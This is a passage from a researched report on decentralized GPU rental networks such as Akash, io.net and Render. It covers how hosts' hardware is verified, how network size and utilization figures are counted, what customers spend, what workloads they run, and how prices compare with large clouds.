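| Image classification with a small model | Every hour |
| Connection speed, at least 90% of the claim | Every 6 hours |
| Ten steps of training a small transformer model | Every day |

A committee of verifiers creates each computing test no more than a second before sending it, so hosts can't work out the answer in advance. Li and colleagues say the tests use at most 0.5% of a machine's capacity.

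They also work out how often a network needs to check by comparing a cheat's gain with the expected penalty, much as in the example above. In their example, a host takes in about 2,400 yuan a day and overstates its capacity by 20%, and a check catches it 90% of the time. If the penalty is permanent exclusion, which they value at a year's revenue (880,000 yuan), a 0.06% chance of a check each day is enough. If the host can lose only its stake, the daily chance has to be roughly 50% for a stake of 1,000 yuan, or 5% for 10,000 yuan.

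The cheaper option works only if the network can keep an excluded host out, so D-PIN checks hosts' identities when they join. The option also works better against hosts who exaggerate than against those who have no GPU. Someone with no GPU has no honest income to lose, and can try again under a new name if the network doesn't check identities. That was largely the situation on io.net in 2024.

The evidence comes from an August 2026 trial at one site in Shanghai with ten eight-GPU servers. The site's total score was 59.5, and it billed about 33,000 unit-hours in its first month, below the maximum of about 42,900. The bills are consistent with the site's capacity and 78% utilization, but this doesn't show whether the unit measures capacity correctly.

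The main argument for the unit is that data sheets gave very different scores from the company's own measurements. AMD's MI300X scored 1.55 from its data sheet but 0.89 when measured, while Huawei's Ascend 910B scored 0.51 from its data sheet and 0.74 when measured. Li and colleagues conclude that data sheets aren't enough. That is plausible, but the formula's weights are still rough estimates from industry experience, so some of the gap could come from the formula. Outsiders can't reproduce the measurements, and three of the ten servers were scored only from data sheets. The paper also reports no trial against a host that was trying to cheat.

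### Audits by third parties

Tests over the internet reveal little about who runs a machine or whether the building has backup power. Akash Network's *Trusted Providers* describes its original design, in which "accreditors" vouched for hosts with signed statements on the blockchain, and customers could choose to deal only with hosts that a particular accreditor had approved. But nobody vetted the accreditors. According to a reply in the Akash forum thread *Provider: How do I get audited attributes?*, anyone could assign any attribute to any host for any reason. Akash Network reported that a specialist firm, Moultrie Audits, later offered bronze, silver and gold audits, with a contract for those that needed sensitive information.

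AEP-86 would replace this system with five levels. Hosts at the first level have only registered. The second level requires a known operator and officially signed software, and the third adds tests of the hardware and its location. To reach the fourth, a host would have to be online at least 99% of the time for 90 days. The fifth would also require an inspection of its data center.

Token holders would approve the auditors, who would each deposit between 1,000 and 100,000 AKT. If two auditors' ratings of the same host were more than one level apart, the system would cancel both ratings and freeze both deposits until a vote, or for 90 days if no vote took place. Hosts would choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. If a host had only one auditor, there would be no second rating to compare. Ratings would last 90 days to a year, and a host could swap its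 hardware in that time, so the proposal also calls for a daily record of the host's inventory.

### Running the same job twice

A genuine GPU with a good rating could still return a wrong answer. Someone who rents a whole machine has less reason to worry about this, because they run their own software and can test the GPU themselves. The risk is greater on networks that hand out small jobs and collect the results. These networks can give some jobs to several hosts and compare the answers.

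Crynux's *A Practical Verification Mechanism for Decentralized GPU Sharing* calculates the stake needed to deter cheating in an extreme case, where one attacker controls 990 of 1,000 hosts. A fake answer would succeed 99.97% of the time, but a $372 stake would still make cheating unprofitable. These figures imply that the attacker gains only about ten cents from each fake answer. If the gain were $10, the required stake would be about $37,200.

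Repeating jobs takes a lot of computing, so networks check only a sample. Different GPU models also round numbers slightly differently, so honest hosts may not produce identical results. Training is especially hard to check because each step builds on the one before. As *Business technical* points out, checking the work at a given point means redoing everything that led up to it. Saved checkpoints reduce how much has to be repeated, and Gensyn, another network, combines them with reproducible calculations. Cryptographic proofs could show that a result is correct without repeating the job, but Li and colleagues consider them far too slow for large models.

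### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about what it is and what software it runs. Anyone can check the signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes.

Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption to hide a job from the machine's owner. The job runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can do this, and so can Nvidia's H100, H200, B100, B200 and GB200, although some early H100s need a firmware update (Akash Network's *Confidential Compute Hardware*). On Akash, the process works as follows, according to Akash Network's *Confidential Compute*:

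1. The customer adds a line to the deployment file, which limits the auction to hosts that advertise the feature.
2. The chosen host's machine starts an encrypted virtual machine and runs the customer's container inside it.
3. The customer sends the machine 64 random bytes.
4. The processor signs a report that includes those bytes, which shows that the report is new. Each GPU supplies a signed report too.
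5. The customer checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates.

A host could still pass the request to a genuine machine elsewhere. To prevent this, the customer can ask for a report tied to their encrypted connection.

Attestation is the strongest evidence that a GPU is genuine, but Akash's list includes only data-center models, so it doesn't help with gaming cards. AEP-86 doesn't require attestation at any level. Benchmarks are still useful because attestation identifies a chip without showing how well it is cooled or connected.

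Hiding the job protects the customer's data but makes it harder for the host to notice misuse. The host can still measure the machine's power use. Li and colleagues cite research that used power readings from an H200 to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy.

### The limits of Akash's version

Akash calls its confidential computing experimental. Memory encryption slows jobs by about 1% to 5%, and GPU protection can add to that. The container has to come from a public registry, where anyone can download it, so a company with a secret model has to load it after the encrypted machine starts. The container also unpacks into memory, where a 10 GB download can take up 20 to 30 GB.

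Osuri says in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that requesting a TEE doesn't prove that the customer got one. The post's example runs a small language model without attestation, so the user is still trusting the host. Its deployment file accepts only hosts with a particular auditor's signature, so the example still depends on the older system of audits.

With protection on, the H100 and H200 receive data from the main processor at only about 4 GB per second, so loading an 80 GB model takes at least 20 seconds. The links between these GPUs aren't encrypted, so if a model is too large for one GPU, data passes between them unprotected. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips fix both problems. According to Nvidia's *Platform Support*, the early-access version of its software for confidential containers supported only one GPU per container, and only with AMD processors. Few Akash hosts offer this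 protection so far, and Osuri warns that customers may get no bids.

On Akash, customers get attestation only if they request it. On Targon, another decentralized network, encrypted machines can't run until they pass remote attestation through an Intel service, according to Targon's *Intel Whitepaper*.

Someone with physical access to the machine may still be able to get at the encrypted data, although Osuri writes that they can't. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that a TEE could be running in "somebody's side-channel lab", where the owner looks for secrets in physical signals such as power use. A large cloud company keeps outsiders away from its machines, but a marketplace host owns the machine and can examine it in private for weeks. The post discusses "Proof of Cloud", a way to show that a TEE belongs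 to a known cloud operator. This could reassure customers of hosts in professional data centers, but it wouldn't help someone who rents out a machine at home.

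## How much computing power do the networks have?

On June 23, 2026, Akash had 249 GPUs online and customers were renting 119 of them, according to *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a post on a personal research site that took the figures from Akash's own data feed. The figures cited for io.net, Aethir and Salad are hundreds or thousands of times higher, but they count different things and have much less public evidence to support them.

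### Four ways to count GPUs

A network can count the GPUs that have ever registered, those online now, those that have passed its hardware checks, or those that customers are renting. The number ever registered never falls, because it includes machines that left years ago. The number verified depends on how strict the checks are. In April 2024, io.net's first round of tests passed ten times as many machines as its final count included.

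Utilization compares two of these counts:

utilization = GPUs rented ÷ GPUs online

A utilization percentage means little without the number of GPUs, since a network with ten GPUs can have 80% utilization. Utilization also rises when idle GPUs leave, even if rentals don't increase. All of these counts treat an old gaming card and an H200 as one GPU each.

### Akash's GPUs

Akash is the easiest network to measure because the research firm Messari publishes quarterly reports on it. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* summarizes the report from May 15, 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, Akash had an average of 334 GPUs online, and customers rented 84 of them. Those figures were down 57.5% and 57.4% from the previous quarter, which implies about 785 online and 197 rented in late 2025.

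The website *Crypto AI Tracker* lists a lower "capacity" of 587 GPUs for late 2025. This is probably the number of idle GPUs, since 785 total GPUs minus 197 in use is 588.

The same confusion would explain why Messari's utilization rate doesn't match the GPU counts. Both TokenPost and MEXC's *AKT After the AI Rally* (2026) give the rate as about 33.7%, but 84 of 334 GPUs is 25%. Dividing the 84 rented GPUs by the 250 idle ones gives 33.6%. The figures for ordinary processors show the same pattern. Customers used 2,420 of 11,690 virtual processors, or 20.7%, but the reported rate is 26.1%, which is 2,420 divided by the 9,270 idle ones. Akash's GPU utilization was therefore probably about 25% in both quarters.

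| Period | GPUs online | GPUs rented | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025, average (calculated) | About 785 | About 197 | 25% |
| First quarter of 2026, average | 334 | 84 | 25% |
| June 23, 2026 | 249 | 119 | 48% |

The last row is a snapshot of one day, so it isn't strictly comparable with the averages, but it suggests that demand recovered while the network kept shrinking. AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally* (2026) reports 217 "available" GPUs around May but doesn't specify whether that includes rented ones.

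### The GPUs that Akash pays for

Akash lost more than half its GPUs in one quarter, but the average number of hosts fell only from 63 to 58. Most likely, Akash had been paying for many of the GPUs and the contracts ran out.

Since 2024, Akash token holders have voted to spend from the network's community fund on hiring GPUs. The first program brought in over 300 GPUs, according to Akash Network (2024). Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3* lists 808 more under the second program. The hourly costs below are calculated from the committed amounts and the average contract length.

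| GPU | Number hired | Committed cost | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 88 | $1.90 million | $2.47 |
| H100 | 456 | $5.80 million | $1.86 |
| A100 | 160 | $2.31 million | $1.65 |
| RTX 4090 | 104 | $0.32 million | $0.35 |

Together, these commitments come to about $10.3 million, roughly twice what customers had spent on Akash in total by early 2026. The net cost is lower because Overclock Labs returns the GPUs' earnings, minus expenses, to the fund. Some of the money also went unspent. Akash Network's *Q4 2025 Report* says 1.6 million AKT of unused incentives went back to the fund that quarter.

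In early 2026, Akash Network's *PIP3.5 — GPU Capacity Maintenance via Provider Incentive Program* warned that popular GPUs would leave the network when their contracts ended. It requested funding to keep 120 GPUs (24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s). The budget allowed $1.50 an hour for an H100, down from about $2.88 in the first program. Meanwhile, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A host whose Akash contract had expired could probably earn more elsewhere.

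This is awkward for the idea that decentralized marketplaces relieve GPU shortages. Akash's supply fell most sharply just as GPUs were becoming scarcer.

Akash was also paying for 32 newer cards under a separate program. If all 152 GPUs it was paying for were online in June 2026, they made up about 61% of the network. Subsidizing supply is a reasonable way to start a marketplace, but it makes the size of Akash depend heavily on what its community fund can afford. The network's size is therefore a poor guide to how much idle hardware owners would offer without subsidies.

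### What the other networks claim

*Akash Network pitches the Homenode thesis*, a news article, says io.net claimed over 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026, about 25 times the roughly 12,000 that io.net itself could confirm in April 2024. The article may have reported registered GPUs as verified ones, since an unconfirmed count puts the number ever registered on io.net at about 327,000, with only a few thousand verified. The article is also unreliable on Akash, reporting roughly 18,000 active leases when Messari's average for the first quarter was 583.

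Aethir claims about 440,000 "containers", a figure that is also unconfirmed and can't be converted into a number of GPUs without knowing how Aethir counts. A container can use several GPUs or share one with other containers. Cloud gaming, one of Aethir's main businesses, favors sharing because one powerful card can serve several players.

Salad reportedly has about 60,000 daily active GPUs, which is more plausible because there are many millions of gaming PCs. But this figure presumably includes PCs that connect for only part of the day. If the average PC were available for eight hours a day, about 20,000 GPUs would be online at a time.

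| Network | Number | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | Over 1,100 | Early 2026 | GPUs ever hired through incentive programs | Akash Network |
| Akash | 249 | June 23, 2026 | GPUs online | *Akash Network AKT* |
| Akash | 119 | June 23, 2026 | GPUs rented | *Akash Network AKT* |
| io.net | Over 300,000 | Early 2026 | "Verified" GPUs, possibly registered ones | *Akash Network pitches the Homenode thesis* |
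| io.net | About 12,000 | April 2024 | Real, active GPUs able to join a cluster | io.net's post-mortem |
| Render | No confirmed count | – | – | – |
| Aethir | About 440,000 | Undated | "Containers" | Unconfirmed claim |
| Salad | About 60,000 | Undated | GPUs active during a day | Unconfirmed claim |

Adding these numbers together would be a mistake, because they count different things and the same GPU could appear in more than one total.

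### Did Akash reach 60% utilization?

Javed's *Akash: 2025 Year in Review* reports "1,000+ GPUs" on the network and average GPU utilization of 60% for 2025. That average is hard to reconcile with a rate of about 25% in the fourth quarter, because the first three quarters would have had to average about 72%. *Crypto AI Tracker* also reports that utilization fell 46% between the third and fourth quarters. That would put the third quarter at about 46% and require an average of about 84% in the first half of the year.

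Spending is another way to check. If 1,000 GPUs had been online all year and customers had rented 60% of them, that would have come to about 5.3 million GPU-hours. Javed puts total spending for the year at $3.15 million, which would be about $0.60 per GPU-hour. Akash was paying hosts about three times that per hour for an H100.

The 60% figure more likely describes the GPUs that Akash was paying for, not the whole network. From December 2024 to November 2025, average utilization was 59.3% for H100s, 57.3% for H200s, 61.6% for A100s and 56.1% for RTX 4090s, according to the PIP3.5 proposal. The average weighted by the number of each model hired is 59%. These were the most attractive GPUs on the network, and some of their use came from Akash's own inference service, AkashML.

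Later figures for rented GPUs are higher. Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) reports that utilization of the renewed GPUs rose from 58.9% in February 2026 to 72.1% in May, and projects 85% for June. Daily revenue rose from $2,297 to $4,950. If all this revenue came from the same 120 GPUs, the average price per rented GPU-hour rose from about $1.35 to $2.38, so most of the revenue growth came from higher prices and the rest from greater use.

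The proposal would let Overclock Labs keep 10% of the revenue from ordinary rentals and 30% from reservations, so the company had a reason to present its results favorably. Outsiders can partly check those results because the money passes through a public wallet. At the budgeted rates, the 120 GPUs cost about $4,566 a day. May's revenue just covered that before the fee, but not after it. The fund would have received $4,455 a day if all the rentals were ordinary and $3,465 if all were reservations. At June's projected revenue of $7,500 a day, the fund would receive more than the GPUs cost in either case.

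### How much have customers spent?

The all-time total of just over $5 million in Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* fits the other figures:

| Period | Spending on Akash | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.38 million | Javed |
| 2025 | $3.15 million | Javed |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 (included above) | $0.46 million | Messari, via TokenPost |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.25 million | Messari, via TokenPost |

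Customers spent about $4.8 million in 2024, 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so only about $0.2 million needs to have come from earlier years. Spending fell 45% between the last two quarters. Even at the $7,500 a day that Akash projected for June 2026, a year's spending would be $2.74 million, less than customers spent in 2025.

Several articles get this badly wrong:

- Crouton Digital's *AKT price outlook* reports the $5 million as spending "within just 90 days", about 20 times Messari's figure for the quarter.
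- Daodu writes that, according to Akash, compute spending reached an all-time high in the first quarter. The running total did, as a running total always does, but quarterly spending fell.
- BlockEden.xyz's *Decentralized Compute for AI* gives Akash a monthly "compute volume" of $3.36 million in the third quarter of 2025. Three such months would come to about $10 million, twice what customers had spent in all the years up to early 2026.
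- DEXTools' *Akash Network in 2026* describes utilization above 80% across "hundreds" of hosts. Messari counted 58 hosts in the first quarter, and the June snapshot shows 61.

Counts of deployments can also mislead, because a program can't run without a lease and most deployments never get one. Javed reports that customers created 3.1 million deployments in 2025, up 466%, but the number of new leases rose only 2.2%, to 126,025. At most about 4% of the deployments therefore led to a lease, compared with up to 22% in 2024. Javed takes the rise in deployments as a sign that AI agents were starting many short jobs, but also mentions a spam attack on the network in March 2025, which could account for some of the deployments without leases.

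New leases rose 27% in the first quarter of 2026, to 43,540, but revenue per new lease fell from about $13.40 to $5.80.

Changing token prices also make figures in tokens hard to interpret. Spending in AKT rose 467% in 2025, but its dollar value only about doubled, because the average value of each AKT spent fell from about $3.20 to $1.20. When AKT is cheaper, the same dollar payment takes more of it. *Crypto AI Tracker* rightly warns against measuring revenue in tokens, but wrongly attributes the growth in AKT revenue to a rising token price.

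Not all the spending comes from outside customers, either. Akash Network budgeted $180,000 for trial credits and $135,000 for coupons in one quarter as part of expanding free trials to all hosts. The total is about 40% of average quarterly spending in 2025, although customers may not have used all of it. *Akash Support Services*, Overclock Labs' request for money from the community fund, also included the cost of running AkashChat, Akash's own chatbot.

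### What $5 million buys

A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, and a GPU-year is 8,760 of them. The conversion from spending is simple:

GPU-years = dollars spent ÷ (price per GPU-hour × 8,760)

At the $1.50 an hour that Akash budgeted for an H100 in early 2026, $5 million buys about 3.3 million GPU-hours, enough to keep 380 GPUs running for a year.

| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $5 million | GPUs running for a year |
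|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 5.0 million | About 570 |
| $1.50 | 3.3 million | About 380 |
| $2.73 (Akash's average for an H100 in late 2026) | 1.8 million | About 210 |

The $1.50 price is realistic. In the first quarter of 2026, 84 rented GPUs would have supplied about 181,000 GPU-hours, and dividing Messari's revenue figure by that gives $1.40 an hour. Some of the $5 million paid for ordinary processors and storage, which lowers the true number of GPU-hours. Rentals of cheap gaming cards raise that number, but those cards do less computing per hour.

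For comparison, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in 2024 that its Colossus data center in Memphis had 100,000 H100s. The largest sites have grown since then. A data center with 100,000 GPUs would provide 3.3 million GPU-hours in about 33 hours. It would have about 400 times as many GPUs as Akash had online in June 2026, and its GPUs would be connected by fast links.

The gap in revenue is just as wide. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs in its own and leased data centers, had revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). Its new managed inference service, which competes more directly with AkashML, grew from $1 million to more than $100 million in booked annual revenue within a few months, according to Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026*. Akash's annualized revenue from GPU rentals was $1.8 million in May.

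Salad could be much larger than Akash, but its GPUs are weaker. Render's draft reward formula counts one H200 as five RTX 4090s. By that rough measure, 20,000 gaming cards online at once would equal fewer than 4,000 H200s, because many gaming PCs have cards slower than a 4090. Slow home internet connections limit the cards further.

Akash has far too few GPUs to train a frontier model from scratch, but one customer could fine-tune or run a powerful open model on a fraction of them. If serving DeepSeek-R1 takes 16 H100s, the 64 H200s that Akash rented in 2026 could run at least four copies.

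### Trying to rent one

A dashboard can show a GPU as online even when customers can't get it. Nanos, Nishball and Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, tested this on Akash in late 2025 for *ClusterMAX 2.0*, the firm's ratings of GPU clouds. They found many consumer GPUs listed but couldn't get an H200 or an H100. They then tried an older AMD data-center card and two Nvidia gaming cards, the 3080 and 4090, and gave up after a few hours without a bid for a 4090.

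They rated Akash "Underperforming" and judged it "basically not ready for any workloads". They said it could quickly rise to Bronze or Silver if it fixed critical problems, including its lack of modern GPUs and "security attestation". Here, "security attestation" probably means an outside audit of the company's security practices, which large customers often require, rather than hardware attestation.

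The result is surprising because Akash had an average of nearly 600 idle GPUs in that quarter. The failure to get an H100 or H200 could have been bad timing, since use of the hired data-center GPUs sometimes exceeded 95%, according to the PIP3.5 proposal. The failure to get a 4090 is harder to explain, because Akash had hired 104 of them and on average almost half were idle. Hosts may have lacked the right combination of memory and storage, or their bidding software may have failed. Since bidding closes after about five minutes, the testers may also have spent most of those hours waiting on an order that could no longer receive bids, with no prompt on the website to start again.

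This was one team's attempt, and it doesn't show how often other customers fail. Akash's payment records show that many did rent GPUs in the same months. But the attempt shows that a GPU can be real, online and idle and still be unavailable to renters, which is a weakness in every count in this section.

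## What do customers run on these networks, and why?

Customers appear to use decentralized GPU marketplaces mostly for 3D rendering and for inference with open models, which anyone can download and run. An outsider has counted only part of the inference. The figures for rendering, fine-tuning and most other work come from the networks themselves.

### Inference on AkashML

AkashML runs open models such as Llama and Qwen and charges by the text token, the unit in which language models read and write. A text token averages about three-quarters of an English word and is unrelated to crypto tokens. AkashML also sells through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many inference providers through one account.

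In early 2026, AkashML was processing 1.7 billion text tokens a day on OpenRouter, Javed reports. According to AMBCrypto, AkashML processed almost 120 billion in April, or about 4 billion a day, and a record 6.58 billion in one day in May. By August 26, the daily count had reached 26.1 billion, according to Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026). Vantage's count is fairly reliable because it comes from OpenRouter's public pages, and OpenRouter handles the traffic itself.

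AkashML is growing fast but is still a small provider. In August, it handled 0.14% of the roughly 18 trillion text tokens a day across all providers. Its share was probably similar in May, since OpenRouter's total was above 3 trillion tokens a day around that time (Asplund, 2026, *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*).

Javed also points out that AkashML was processing more than Cloudflare on OpenRouter. By August, Cloudflare was ahead again with 31.1 billion, and CoreWeave had 226.7 billion. Overtaking Cloudflare on OpenRouter was not strong evidence of scale, because Cloudflare's main business is delivering and protecting websites.

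Vantage estimates AkashML's August sales at $11,500 a day, or about $0.44 per million text tokens. This estimate is less certain than the token count. By default, Vantage multiplies usage by list prices and ignores discounts for repeated input, according to its *Methodology*, so actual sales may be lower.

Some of these customers don't know they are using Akash. AMBCrypto quotes Osuri celebrating what "abstracting away crypto rails" can achieve. A developer who picks AkashML on OpenRouter is probably looking at price and speed, and may not care about decentralization.

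### How many GPUs does AkashML need?

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so 1.7 billion text tokens a day is about 19,700 a second. To convert this into GPUs, we need to know how fast one GPU works. DeepSeek published figures for its own service in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). Over 24 hours in February 2025, the service read 608 billion text tokens and wrote 168 billion, using an average of about 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. That gives

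776 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 1,814 GPUs ≈ 4,950 text tokens per second per GPU

| Period | AkashML's text tokens per day | Per second | GPUs needed at DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.7 billion | 19,700 | 4 |
| April 2026, average | 4.0 billion | 46,300 | 9 |
| May 2026, record day | 6.58 billion | 76,200 | 15 |
| August 26, 2026 | 26.1 billion | 302,000 | 61 |

These are probably underestimates. DeepSeek runs a large system that it has tuned for its own models, and more than half of its input was text it had already processed and stored. AkashML also needs spare GPUs for busy hours. At a fifth of DeepSeek's efficiency, AkashML would have needed about 20 GPUs in early 2026 and 305 in August. Akash had only 249 GPUs online in June, so AkashML probably runs at more than a fifth of DeepSeek's efficiency, unless the network grew over the summer or AkashML also used GPUs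 from elsewhere.

Either way, 1.7 billion text tokens a day sounds like much more computing than it is. One to three eight-GPU machines could handle it.

### Agents and other work on Akash

Less is known about what other Akash customers run. Akash Network's *Prop 273*, a 2024 funding request, names customers including the chatbot company Venice.ai, the AI developers Prime Intellect and Nous Research, and the University of Texas at Austin. TokenPost reports that Messari attributes the network's mix of hardware use, with little demand for storage, to AI inference and related tasks. That is a reasonable guess, but Messari can see only what hardware customers rent, and storage demand may be low because customers with a lot of data avoid Akash for other reasons.

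A newer use is running AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Akash Agents, launched on March 26, 2026, lets customers start one of two open-source agents, OpenClaw or Hermes, with one click. OpenClaw connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. The customer supplies an AkashML key, so the language model runs on AkashML while the agent runs in its own container. That container may not need a GPU, so a rise in agents can add many leases without much GPU use.

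TokenPost reports that daily leases grew faster after Akash Agents launched. This could continue a trend from the first quarter, when leases rose but revenue fell, which suggests smaller or cheaper jobs. Akash Agents launched too late to explain much of that quarter's results, but customers could already start OpenClaw from a template in Akash's Console.

### io.net, Aethir and Salad

io.net also sells inference on OpenRouter, but much less of it. Vantage counted 2.5 billion text tokens on August 26, worth an estimated $307. At DeepSeek's rate, about six GPUs could do this. The count leaves out customers who rent GPUs from io.net directly, which is where fine-tuning would show up. io.net advertises customers such as the image generator Leonardo.Ai and the AI music company Wondera, but a few success stories don't show how much of its capacity is in use or what for.

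Aethir has started selling inference too. It launched Aethir Mesh on June 3, 2026, with open models including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, according to Own Your Mind's *Compute providers are climbing the stack* (2026). Aethir wasn't among the OpenRouter providers that Vantage listed in August, so there is no comparable count for it.

Salad's hardware limits what it can run. It mostly offers gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 and 5090 and doesn't publicly list H100s, according to *Top 70+ Cloud GPU Providers* (Dogan, 2026). These cards suit batch inference, which means processing a large set of inputs when nobody is waiting for each answer. For example, if a PC is transcribing one of a customer's 10,000 recordings when its owner starts a game, another PC can redo that recording. Salad's figure of 60,000 daily GPUs doesn't measure how many such jobs it runs.

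Newer companies want to use gaming PCs for chat as well. Abu Dhabi-based Far Labs plans to split a model across several PCs and, before launching its platform, claimed a delay of 100 milliseconds or less, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*.

### Rendering and image generation on Render

Render's main business is still 3D rendering. The network had rendered 63 million frames by late 2025, according to Solana Compass's AI-generated notes on a talk by the Render Network Foundation. That is about 30 days of film at 24 frames a second, though a single frame can take from seconds to hours to render.

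Rendering suits scattered GPUs because each frame is a separate job. The notes describe a New York exhibition of 12 pieces made at 18K resolution, which is far sharper than a cinema screen. Some pieces took a week on Render and would have taken more than two years on one high-end desktop. About 100 such desktops working in parallel would give a similar speedup.

Render offers its newer AI computing service to customers under the name Dispersed. The service's first user was OTOY Studio, which offers more than 600 AI models for artists. OTOY Studio's use shows that the service works, but it is weak evidence of outside demand because OTOY founded Render.

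Some customers may also come for discounts. The Render Network Foundation's draft plan for data-center GPUs would let the foundation add free credit to customers' deposits. In its example, a $400 grant on top of a $2,000 deposit lowers the price of an H200 from $2.00 an hour to $1.67.

The plan also says that gaming cards can't run some of the leading image and video models. It says video models need 80 to 141 GB of memory, while an RTX 4090 has 24 GB. Render can therefore offer smaller image models on its usual hardware but needs data-center GPUs for the most demanding models.

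| Network | Main evidence of what customers run | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | 26.1 billion text tokens on August 26, 2026 | OpenRouter, via Vantage |
| io.net | 2.5 billion text tokens on the same day; customer stories | OpenRouter, via Vantage; io.net |
| Render | 63 million frames by late 2025 | Render Network Foundation |
| Aethir | Launch of an inference service | No count |
| Salad | Types of GPU on offer | No count of jobs |

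### Why large training doesn't fit

When several machines train a model together, each usually works on different data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The machines have to combine these proposed changes, called gradients, before the next step. For a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of gradients is 16 GB, or 128 gigabits.

Render's draft requires hosts to have a download speed of at least 100 megabits per second. At that speed,

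128,000 megabits ÷ 100 megabits per second = 1,280 seconds ≈ 21 minutes

The upload takes even longer, about 28 minutes at the required minimum of 75 megabits per second. Inside a server, H100s can send each other 450 GB per second, so the same transfer takes about 0.04 seconds. Over 100,000 training steps, the transfers would take about an hour inside a server and more than four years over the home connection.

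Inference avoids this problem. A host downloads the 16 GB model once and then exchanges only prompts and answers. A 1,000-token answer is a few kilobytes, which takes less than a thousandth of a second to send at 100 megabits per second. MEXC likewise says that independent jobs adapt well to Akash, while long training runs take more work to coordinate.

Small fine-tuning jobs suit these networks because they can run inside one machine, where the links between GPUs are fast. Many fine-tuning methods also freeze the original model and train a small add-on, which needs less memory. Customers can also train several small models in parallel. Two of Akash's student ambassadors did this on Akash at a 24-hour hackathon to develop a system that recognizes hand gestures.

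Low-communication training narrows the gap by having machines exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. If they exchange 16 GB every 500 steps, the 21-minute transfer adds only about 2.6 seconds per step, and compression reduces this further. The largest published run over the internet by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Templar, a project on the Bittensor crypto network, trained it on about 1.1 trillion text tokens, less than a tenth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The run showed that a fairly large model can be trained across separate sites, but each site still needed several data-center GPUs because a model of that size doesn't fit on a gaming card.

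### Prices for the same GPU

Price is the most obvious reason to use a decentralized marketplace. The table compares prices for one H100 for one hour.

| Service | Price per hour | What the price is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | $1.49 | Lowest price, October 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| Lium | $1.79 | Median, November 2026 | Sarı |
| Akash | $2.73 | Average, late 2026 | Akash |
| All tracked clouds | $3.92 | Median, November 2026 | Sarı |
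| AWS | $5.97 | Capacity booked and paid for in advance, October 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| Microsoft Azure | $6.98 | Listed price, October 2026 | IntuitionLabs |

The prices come from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), and Akash's price page. Akash's average price is 30% below Sarı's median and 54% below the AWS price. Lium is a GPU marketplace on Bittensor.

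Older or promotional comparisons make the price gap look bigger. *What Is Akash Network?* (Rabbit, 2026) lists an H100 at $1.20 to $1.80 on Akash and at least $4.50 on AWS, implying a saving of 60% or more. Akash's own late-2026 average is well above $1.80.

Subsidies may also have held prices down. Akash Network's *Prop 303* reports that the GPUs Akash rented under its first two programs had returned nearly 500,000 AKT to the community fund, or about $600,000 at $1.20, the average value of AKT spent on the network in 2025. Akash had committed about $10.3 million to the second program alone. Many contracts were still running, so the final shortfall would have been smaller, but Akash could afford to rent these GPUs out for less than they cost. By May 2026, revenue from the renewed GPUs roughly covered their cost.

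Shortages are another reason to look beyond the large clouds. SemiAnalysis describes customers in spring 2026 competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, on AWS. But B200s were also too scarce and expensive for Akash, which dropped a plan to rent 32 of them, according to Akash Network's *Prop 315*.

### What the hourly price leaves out

A cheaper GPU can still make a job more expensive if the customer has to repeat work or spend time on setup. Allen and colleagues say that decentralized AI needs more rigorous cost comparisons with centralized services. A simple version is

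total cost = hourly price × (useful hours + hours lost to interruptions) + extra setup

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on eight H100s. Hosts on Akash interrupt the job three times a day, and each time the company has to repeat half an hour of work and spend another half hour restarting elsewhere. An engineer who costs $100 an hour spends four more hours on setup than on an ordinary cloud. This example uses invented figures for the interruptions and setup time, and GPU prices from the table above.

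| | One-day job | Ten-day job |
|---|---|---|
| Akash: useful GPU time | $524 | $5,242 |
| Akash: interruptions | $66 | $655 |
| Akash: extra setup | $400 | $400 |
| **Akash: total** | **$990** | **$6,297** |
| Median cloud | $753 | $7,526 |
| AWS | $1,146 | $11,462 |

Akash is cheaper than AWS for both the one-day and the ten-day job. It costs more than the median cloud for the one-day job but becomes cheaper after about two and a half days. Setup is the larger extra cost in the one-day job, but interruptions cost more in the ten-day job because their cost grows with the job's length. Setup is paid only once, so a customer who already knows Akash, or whose job runs for weeks, gets more of the advertised saving.

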